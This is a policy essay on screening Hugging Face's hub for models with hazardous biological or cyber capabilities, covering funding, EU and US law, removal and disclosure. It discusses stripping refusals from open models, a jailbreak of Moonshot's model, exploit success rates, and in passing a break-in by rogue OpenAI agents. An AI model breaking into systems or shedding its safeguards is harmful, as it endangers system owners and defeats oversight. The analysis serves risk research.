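Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by late November. Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had championed the deal, resigned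 on 12 November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face gave no further details about the deal's status. Until the sale closes, the two companies are separate and Nvidia can't order Hugging Face to screen the models it hosts.

Nvidia could easily pay for screening. It reported $96.2 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1.9 million in less than three minutes and the high-case figure of $111 million in about two and a half hours.

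When Nvidia announced the purchase, it said it could help improve safety and model evaluation on the hub, among other things. This is the closest either company has come to offering a screen, but it is not very close, because "safety" could mean more malware scanning and "model evaluation" could mean another leaderboard.

Nvidia's incentives are mixed. It sells the chips that run many downloaded models, and it says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub, with more than 500 models. If a screen found hazardous models, governments might restrict open weights, which would hurt both businesses. An attack traced to a model on a hub that Nvidia owned would probably hurt it more, but companies often neglect small chances of large losses.

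Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest if it ran the screen, because it would be judging its own models alongside those of its competitors. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the hub neutral between suppliers of chips and cloud services, but an uploader whose model was flagged could still reasonably question the result. Nvidia could avoid much of this conflict by paying an outside body to choose the tests and assess the models.

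### Developers of base models

The leading AI companies already have the staff and tests for screening. Epoch AI says it is standard practice to assess the risks of leading language models and test them for dangerous biological capabilities before release. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are expanding this work and that all three vet users who want access to advanced capabilities. But vetting works only for models that stay on a company's own computers.

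A developer of open models could start by screening its own model family. At the low estimate of 50 cents per short test, the computing time to test all 151,448 Qwen derivatives would cost Alibaba about $76,000. Testing another 200 a day for a year would add about $37,000. Repairs, longer tests and expert assessments would cost more, but these are small sums for a company of Alibaba's size.

A model's developer has little reason to pay for screening. A hazardous finding would embarrass the developer, which could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Some developers may not respond to problems in their own models. Mindgard said that it had told Moonshot about getting past the refusals of Moonshot's model, and that it had received no reply when CBS News reported the story.

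Companies that sell access to closed models have more reason to examine open ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stokel-Walker reports that the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Anthropic competes with such models, so readers may want someone else to repeat the tests, but a rival can be a useful examiner because it has no reason to overlook faults.

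Anthropic tested one famous model, and OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss covered versions that OpenAI had trained itself. Neither project included models uploaded by other people.

### Government institutes

Government institutes have no product to protect, and they can work with classified information. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce told CAISI, which is part of the department, to lead unclassified tests of AI systems that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Screening a hub would fit that assignment well. In September 2025 CAISI downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran them on its own servers and published an evaluation. That is probably the closest a government has publicly come to testing a hub's contents, but it covered only a few prominent base models from one developer.

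The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and gives away Inspect, a program for running such tests automatically. A screener could use Inspect for the early stages. The institute has focused mostly on the strongest models. This makes sense given its limited staff, since one new base model can matter more than 1,000 fine-tunes of an old one.

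The EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand information from their developers, evaluate the models itself and appoint independent experts to help. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on risks that included biological, chemical and cyber threats. That is several times the low estimate of what a screen would cost. But the Office's powers apply to companies with duties under the Act, and most people who upload derivatives have no such duties.

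A government could also start with scientific papers. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, proposed that governments regularly review the literature for signs of dangerous capabilities in published tools. Halstead preferred this to having experts try to misuse the tools, because if a tool designed a new virus, checking the design could mean making the virus. The Global Risk Index later did a review of this kind, but a research organisation and a think tank produced it, not a government.

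One obstacle is that no single agency is responsible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington, several of whom blamed slow progress on fragmented responsibility and a lack of champions. One of the report's policy options is a "rapid AI×Bio evaluation capability", a standing team that could measure how much AI helps with biological tasks and track changes over time. Such a team could run the last stage of a screen.

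### Non-profits and their funders

SecureBio has restricted biology questions and specialists who can judge the answers, both of which Hugging Face seems to lack. But without money for computing or access to the hub's logs, SecureBio would struggle to run the early stages alone.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, describes RAND's tests of "a few" open-weight models. She reports that their capabilities were comparable to those of leading closed models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. The study resembles the expert stage of a screen, applied to models the researchers had chosen in advance.

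A larger project could be organised like Epoch AI's database of biology models. Sentinel Bio, which funds pandemic prevention, commissioned the database after paying for an earlier collection in 2024. The public version leaves out the information on safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request. A funder could likewise pay for a screen, make the statistics public and restrict access to the list of models.

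Non-profits have the clearest incentive, because their purpose is to reduce such risks. They are more likely to lack long-term funding than incentive. A grant usually pays for a project that ends, while keeping a screen up to date would cost at least $530,000 a year.

### The EU rule on modified models

The EU AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and places it on the European market. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission explained when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider too. The criterion is the amount of computation used for training:

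computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A modifier would have to use more than 2.4 × 10²³ to become a provider. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 novels, takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/50,000 of that threshold. Most adapters need even fewer, and merges and quantizations usually involve little or no training.

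Even a very expensive fine-tune can fall below the threshold. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ without crossing it. On processors that run at 300 trillion operations per second, that is about three million GPU-hours, or $6 million at $2 an hour.

Most providers also have no duty to look for hazardous capability. The Act requires them to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, and some must also keep technical documentation. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must test for serious dangers and reduce them. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Training the eight-billion-parameter model in the example took about one-fourteenth of that.

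| Model on the hub | Who must test it for serious hazards |
|---|---|
| Base model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Its developer |
| Ordinary fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization of that model | Nobody |
| Derivative that adds more than a third of the original computation | The modifier, for the changes made |
| Smaller base model, and its ordinary derivatives | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the base model |
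| Specialised biological model | Nobody in most cases |

The developer of a systemic-risk model has to consider foreseeable misuse, which could include how others might modify the model, but it does not have to check each derivative. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, so uncensored models are among the derivatives that nobody has to test.

Most biological models fall outside the Act for a different reason. Halstead, writing soon after the EU passed it, concluded that it did not cover AI-enabled biological tools. Many do too few kinds of tasks to count as general-purpose. They also don't fit the Act's list of high-risk uses, which depends on what the developer intends and does not include biological weapons. A future model that combined a chatbot with strong biological design skills could qualify.

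The one-third rule is easy to apply, and it spares hobbyists from paperwork meant for large companies. But the amount of computation used is a poor measure of whether a derivative has become more dangerous, because training on a small, well-chosen virology dataset could add more risk than training on a trillion tokens of ordinary web text.

### What hosts must do

The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model, not the company that runs the hub, as the model's provider. The hub's duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Act protects hosts from liability for illegal material that users upload, unless they know about it and fail to act quickly. Hosts must also give people a way to report it.

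The law forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. It also covers illegal content, and a model with advanced virology knowledge is not obviously illegal. A hub could therefore follow the law without running a capability test.

Under the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. It can lose that protection if it knows about illegal material, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against looking. The company would have to act on anything illegal that a screen found, but screening would not automatically make it liable for everything on the hub.

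If the Commission designates a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the platform must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security. The Commission had not designated Hugging Face by late 2025. Lilly says the hub has more than 18 million registered developers worldwide, although the legal count also includes visitors without accounts. Designation would be the most direct way under existing EU law to require Hugging Face to consider hazardous models, but the company could still choose how to do so.

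No US federal law requires a hub to test models for hazardous capability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over material that their users provide, but it is unclear whether courts would treat model weights as such material. In January 2025, the institute that later became CAISI published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Its advice is voluntary and written mainly for developers, though it also considers other companies in the AI supply chain.

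The United States briefly had a reporting rule for large biological models, though it would have done little for a hub. It required developers to tell the government about their plans and safeguards if training used more than a set amount of computation. According to Halstead, the rule applied to at most three publicly known models. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

### The July 2026 letter on open weights

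Any plan to screen a hub has to deal with the case for keeping models open. In July 2026, Nvidia and other technology companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. Mint reported 25 signatory companies, CBS News more than 70, and Nvidia later reported more than 200 companies and organisations, so the list probably grew. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, signed the letter, according to Fortune (2026).

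The companies argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible, encourage competition and let businesses control the technology they use. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but thought prohibition was the wrong response. They also argued that openness lets more people find and fix security weaknesses, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face relied on open models to investigate the OpenAI agents' attack, which supports this last point.

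Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and wrote that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". One reason to agree with him is that developers can't update the copies people already have. In the RAND interview, Guerra said it was unclear whether anyone would ever make safeguards that users can't remove. She also noted that people can get around the safeguards on closed models.

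Supporters of open weights sometimes argue that hubs add little danger because a determined criminal could remove a model's safeguards anyway. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that criminals could do this but told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made versions to everyone was a different matter. Both points seem right, because a hub makes little difference to an expert attacker but helps an unskilled one more, though the unskilled attacker is less able to carry out a complicated attack.

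The defensive argument is strongest for computer security. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's owner can often fix it within days. Capable models also help biological defence. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. But testing and distributing a vaccine takes months, so an attacker who gets the model on the same day as defenders may have an advantage.

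None of this is a strong objection to screening. The letter opposed prohibitions, and screening a model doesn't prohibit anyone from releasing or using it. Testing public models is a good example of the outside scrutiny that the companies say openness allows. Supporters of open weights could still worry that if a screen found ten hazardous models among three million, a legislator might use those ten to justify restricting the rest.

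### Testing the explanations

Outsiders have already screened the hub for malware, uncensored models and tools that undress people in photographs. They had no legal duty to do so, and the hub was just as open. These three cases can't settle why no one has screened for hazardous capability, but they help show which explanations are convincing.

A company can ignore the subject because it has no legal duty to act, but that can't be the only reason no one has paid for screening. No law specifically requires Hugging Face to work with malware scanners, but it works with several, probably because infected files drive users away. A model with hazardous virology skills doesn't harm the person who downloads it, so ordinary users are unlikely to complain.

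Cost does not explain why the largest companies have not acted, since a well-designed screen might cost so little. It matters more for smaller organisations. Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of biological models, and a research group with one small model is unlikely to have money for expert testing. Cost could also deter a funder who expects it to be near the high case, which nobody can rule out until a pilot has measured the time per model.

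The shortage of experts is a better explanation, because none of the other three screens needed specialists to judge laboratory advice. Even in the low case, the final assessments would take one team nearly two years, and AI companies want the same specialists to test their own models.

Evaluation is already too slow for the leading models. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. If assessments of a few leading models take that long to reach policymakers, it is understandable that nobody has volunteered to assess their derivatives.

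The US government's BioWatch programme, which monitors the air in cities for biological agents, has often raised false alarms over harmless natural microbes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that these errors undermined trust in the system and made it harder to respond quickly. A hub screen that produced thousands of false alarms could have the same problem.

The lack of an agreed threshold may matter even more, because a screener has to know what counts as a hit. OpenAI judges a model by how much it helps novices, Meta compared its model with existing ones, and the Global Risk Index also counted availability. The same virology fine-tune could pass one of these tests and fail another. Guerra told RAND that testing the whole path from a model's answer to an attack is very hard, so researchers have to rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Malware analysts have an easier task because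 they can usually settle a disagreement by examining the code.

Some experts may doubt that derivatives are more dangerous than their base models. OpenAI's worst-case tests partly support this doubt, since much of the gain may have come from removing refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. If that is generally true, experts could learn most of what they need by testing a few dozen strong base models with their refusals removed.

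This is probably the best reason for not screening the whole hub, but it doesn't apply to every model there. Small biological models often have no base model that experts have tested, and Kahana and colleagues found obscure fine-tunes that greatly outperformed their popular relatives at mathematics. Nobody has published a similar comparison for virology or chemistry across a large family of models. Until someone does, the doubt is a reasonable guess, which a modest screen could test.

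Hugging Face's commitment to openness affects how it approaches screening, but it explains reluctance to remove or restrict models better than it explains the absence of tests. Mint reports that after Huang resigned, Delangue promised to fight for open-source AI "harder than ever". The company already scans for malware and removes some models, though, so it does not regard every check as an attack on openness.

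The evidence therefore suggests that the main obstacle is the need for experts and thresholds, and that it is made worse because different organisations hold the necessary resources. Hugging Face could supply the logs, SecureBio could supply the questions, and a company or foundation could pay for the computing and the experts' time. They would have to agree on who sees the results and who decides that a model is hazardous. None of them has a duty to start the negotiation, and each can reasonably regard it as someone else's job.

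## What can be done about a flagged model

A screen would produce a short list of models. Experts could then test each one, or a hub could write to the uploader, restrict access, remove the files or tell a government. How much each step achieves depends largely on whether people have already copied the model, because a hub can't take back a copy on someone's own computer.

### Testing, notices and reports

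Expert testing should come first, since many flagged models will be false alarms. It is just as useful after copies have spread, because the result applies to every copy with the same weights.

Removing GLM-5.3 from a hub would not change the hacking ability that tests have found in it. In Anthropic's browser tests, the model succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Anthropic's own Claude Mythos in 14% of 410, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The two rates are close enough that the gap could easily be chance. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion in a separate evaluation.

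A notice helps most when the uploader doesn't know that the model is hazardous. A university group that learned this about its protein model might take the files down or start checking who wants them. Notifying someone who advertises a model for attacks is less useful, because they already know what it is for.

Hugging Face already sends notices about other kinds of content. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member who posts as no-mad told the owner of a Space that the company had flagged the page after a private report. The owner could still edit the Space and have it restored by removing the offending material and adding safeguards. In a similar thread, no-mad warned another owner after several reports. This approach suits a Space because everyone who uses it goes through the owner's program, but changing a model's weights on the hub doesn't change the copies people have already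 downloaded.

A report to a government can help even if every attacker has the model. Officials could warn the makers of software that the model can attack, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives developers access to a model as capable as Mythos so that they can patch their programs before such models are released. For a biological model, a government could ask companies that sell custom DNA to check their customers more carefully. Once a model has spread, reporting it is probably more useful than taking it down, provided that the agency receiving the report acts on it.

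### What Hugging Face's rules allow

Hugging Face's content policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, copied this wording in May 2026 (*Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). The clause doesn't mention biology or chemistry. The company could still act on a virology model, because it reserves the right to moderate beyond its listed categories when AI developments create new risks (ConductAtlas, *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*).

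After reviewing a report, Hugging Face staff can ask the uploader for changes, lower the repository's ranking, add a "Not for All Audiences" label, disable access or suspend the account. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* notes that the policy sets no deadlines for handling complaints and doesn't explain when staff should move from one step to the next. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that when users flag a model as high risk, staff can also ask the uploader to make it private or turn on "gating", which makes people request access before downloading it.

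Gating restricts access only if somebody checks the requests. Stokel-Walker found an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose files were available to anyone who accepted the uploader's conditions. For gating to keep attackers out, the hub would have to check requests itself or choose someone other than the uploader to do it.

Lin and colleagues report that the company acts on uncensored models only when users report them. Enforcement seems to work similarly for sexual deepfakes. The policy bans such images, but Engadget reports that AI Forensics found "virtually no safeguards" to stop people from uploading tools that make them. By contrast, the hub scans for malware without waiting for a complaint.

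### The restricted-audience label

Lin and colleagues (2025) found the "Not for All Audiences" label on 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%), and they treat these as models that Hugging Face had identified as breaking its policy. But according to the newsletter, any user can propose the label, and the uploader then decides whether to accept it. The 16.5% therefore includes labels accepted by uploaders as well as labels applied by staff, and staff may have labelled far fewer models.

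The label may also have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 of the models were advertised for erotic or other adult role-play, and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Many uploaders probably use the label as a warning about sexual content.

Not all the unlabelled models are examples of poor enforcement. The list includes the original Mistral 7B, which has nearly 20 million downloads and counts as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation. A rule that removed every model on the list would remove Mistral 7B, the base of thousands of ordinary derivatives.

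The label shows visitors a message that they can click through, as ConductAtlas explains, so it doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model.

### The model removed in October 2026

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the uploader still had other models on the hub advertised as unrestricted, one of them updated within the previous few days. Other accounts offered models marketed for attacks, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

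Part of the difference may come from the policy's wording, which covers content "designed" for attacks. A model's name can be enough to show that purpose. A general uncensored model may be just as capable, but its maker's intent is harder to prove. The wording doesn't explain why models openly marketed for attacks stayed up. Staff may not have received reports about them, or may have read the descriptions differently.

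A rule based on purpose is easy to enforce, but an uploader can get around it by choosing a less revealing name. A rule based on capability would treat equally capable models alike, whatever their names. To enforce it, Hugging Face would need test results, which its staff can't get from reading a model card.

### Defensive uses

Security workers also have reasons to want models that don't refuse. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after a closed model's safeguards blocked the work. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

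Delangue concluded from this that all defenders, not just a selected few, need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones", in a post quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. The post is the clearest public statement of Hugging Face's position, but it comes from the chief executive and is not a moderation rule. His view is in tension with a policy that bans content designed to attack systems, because defenders use some of the same tools.

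According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann says that most of the demand for uncensored models comes from legitimate research. He develops a tool for making them, so he has an interest in that being true. Woodward criticizes Hugging Face for hosting them but accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks that the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Nobody seems to have counted how many users are defenders. 10a Labs judged that the three-quarters of applications on GitHub that weren't explicitly malicious could serve legitimate or malicious purposes.

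The break-in is better evidence for open models than for uncensored ones, because the accounts name GLM-5.2 itself and don't mention a derivative without refusals. Vetted access to closed models can also meet part of the need. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the attack, and Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of refusing everyone. But a small firm under attack at night may not have time to apply for access, while the open model is already available.

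These arguments are all about computer security. Virologists may also need a model that answers questions about pathogens, but there are far fewer of them than people who defend networks, so vetting virologists individually would be more practical.

### Is removal futile?

The main objection to removing models is that copies survive. 10a Labs concludes that taking down an original barely reduces its availability, because other accounts have usually repackaged it and some copies are on other registries. One of the largest publishers of compressed copies, an account with 936 of them, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't explain why, but says the models are still available as copies elsewhere.

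Suppose a model exists in four repositories on a hub, and staff find each one with a probability of 90%. If the searches are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Lineage records and checksums would help the hub find all four together and lower that figure, but they can't help with copies on another company's site. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other platforms, mostly on the Chinese platforms OpenCSG and ModelScope.

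But the other 67% did not turn up on any of the five. Some were probably there under different names, which Lin and colleagues would have missed because they searched for the original uploader and model name. They also didn't check Ollama, a program with its own model registry that lets people install a model with one command. Even so, copying is less widespread than the objection suggests.

404 Media reported that Civitai, another hub, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. The outlet later found about 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. About nine in ten had therefore not reappeared there, though they may exist on other sites or on people's disks. A determined group can still undo part of a removal, and the restored models may well be the ones people wanted most.

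Removing a flagged model works much better when it is done early. If half of a model's eventual downloads come in its first week, half of the rest in its second, and so on, removing it after one week prevents half of the downloads, while removing it after four weeks prevents only about 6%.

| Removal after upload | Downloads prevented |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 74% |
| 1 week | 50% |
| 3 weeks | 13% |
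| 6 weeks | 2% |

The assumption that downloads halve each week fits Hugging Face's report that interest in a model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks. On that assumption, half of a model's downloads would happen during a week of expert testing. To avoid this, the hub could lower a new model's ranking or gate it as soon as it fails two automated tests. At the error rates assumed in the cost estimate, this would delay about two harmless models a month.

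Fewer downloads don't guarantee fewer copies, because one person with an automatic conversion program can republish a model within hours. 10a Labs did not measure how quickly models are usually republished, so it is hard to say how often a three-day response would be too late.

A developer can act even earlier, before releasing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Stronger refusals have limited value in a model that others can alter. The delay would have been more useful if Z.ai had also shared the model with software companies so they could look for flaws.

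Removing a model also makes it harder to get, and many people use whatever is easiest to install. In 10a Labs' GitHub data, 30% of the applications use one family of uncensored models, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. Making a model harder to find would therefore probably reduce casual misuse, although Hugging Face alone couldn't do much about Ollama.

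Removing a flagged model from a hub would be less likely to stop a trained biologist planning an attack than a casual user, because the biologist might spend weeks looking for the right model. It might still hinder some biologists, since someone who is good at growing viruses may be bad at finding and running unfamiliar software. But removal is likely to prevent many small harms more reliably than a single large one.

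These replies are much stronger for new uploads than for old ones. Dealing with old uploads means searching for copies of models that have been public for years. Screening new uploads can find a model before it has spread, and Hugging Face, unlike any outsider, could run the first tests before making the repository public.

### Measuring without removing anything

Even if the futility objection were right and removing models never worked, a screen could still measure what the most capable open derivative can do. This would help forecasters predict when freely available models will be able to give a novice serious help with a weapon. Forecasters usually follow famous base models, so if some derivatives are more capable, freely available models will reach that threshold earlier than the forecasts suggest.

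Scores on the text-only version of VCT give a rough idea of how much earlier. The best open score rose from 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, to 56.4% for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, or about 1.6 points a month. If a derivative is *g* points better than the best base model and base models improve by *r* points a month, the derivative is ahead by

lead in months = *g* ÷ *r*

In the Llama family that Kahana and colleagues tested, the best fine-tune beat the best popular version by four points on general questions. In virology, a lead of that size would put the fine-tune about two and a half months ahead, and a 40-point lead, like the one they found on a mathematics test in another family, would put it about two years ahead. Nobody knows whether the lead in hazardous subjects is closer to four points or 40.

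A screen meant to measure what open models can do can tolerate more missed models than one meant for control. If a control screen misses two of ten hazardous models, both stay available to attackers. A measurement screen only has to find the most capable model, and if it misses that one, the best model it does find still gives a lower bound on what open models can do. It can also discard every derivative that scores well below the best base model, which would save most of the expert time.

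However, the highest score in a large group probably overstates that model's ability. If 1,000 fine-tunes would each answer 50% of all virology questions correctly, chance alone would give the best of them about 66% on a 100-question test. That error is as large as ten months of progress at the rate above. The screener should therefore retest the top-scoring models on new questions and use only the second score.

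Measuring the capabilities of derivatives on public hubs would also help check the worst-case tests that developers run before a release. If a hobbyist's derivative of gpt-oss scored clearly higher than OpenAI's own worst-case versions on the same tests, OpenAI's method would have underestimated the risk. If thousands of derivatives all scored lower, OpenAI's estimate would look more reliable.

One release can quickly change estimates of how far open models lag. On an internal Anthropic test of taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. A forecaster who had looked only at Kimi and DeepSeek would have thought open models were much further behind. Tom's Hardware also reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, the lighter version, could build an attack from several known flaws for about $20.

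### Who should see the list

Publishing a list of confirmed hazardous models would save an attacker nearly all the work of screening. Someone looking for ten useful models among 850,000 has the same problem as the screener and far less money. Publishing the names of infected files, by contrast, helps people avoid them.

The danger of publishing a list of flagged models depends on how hard the models are to find without it. Lin and colleagues plan to publish their list of uncensored models, along with examples of the models' answers to harmful requests. They argue that the benefits to society substantially outweigh the small added risk. This argument is fairly convincing for the list, since most of the models turn up in a keyword search. It would be much less convincing for a list of capable virology models with blank model cards.

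The Global Risk Index is more cautious. Its public version gives the number of tools at each risk level, and only the private version names them. A hub screen could do the same by publishing how many models it tested, how many exceeded each threshold and the best score. Small categories would need care, because a description such as "one fine-tune of a named base model, uploaded in March" might be enough to identify the model.

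Reporting a hazardous model can also reveal its name. When a user reports a repository on Hugging Face, the site opens a public discussion, according to its *Moderation* page. That suits a complaint about a broken model, but it would draw attention to a hazardous one. The notice about a private report shows that staff receive some complaints privately, and a screener should use that route.

Anyone with an older copy of a hub's metadata can see which models have disappeared, so even a quiet removal is not fully secret. Academic researchers had a spreadsheet of the models Civitai deleted, and 404 Media used it to trace them. If a hub removed only ten models in a month and all of them had failed a virology test, the removals would amount to a published list of flagged models. Removing them together with ordinary spam and malware would make them harder to pick out.

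Secrecy also causes problems. Uploaders can't contest a finding they haven't heard about, and outside researchers can't check whether the experts were right. Notifying uploaders confidentially would solve the first problem, and giving a small group of independent reviewers the full results could partly solve the second. Lin and colleagues told Hugging Face and five other platforms about their findings before publishing, and two of the six, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

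Security researchers often keep a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it, then publish the details. There is no equivalent point for naming a hazardous model, because nobody can patch the copies. The names of flagged models might become safe to publish once much stronger models were freely available, but the list would then be of little use.
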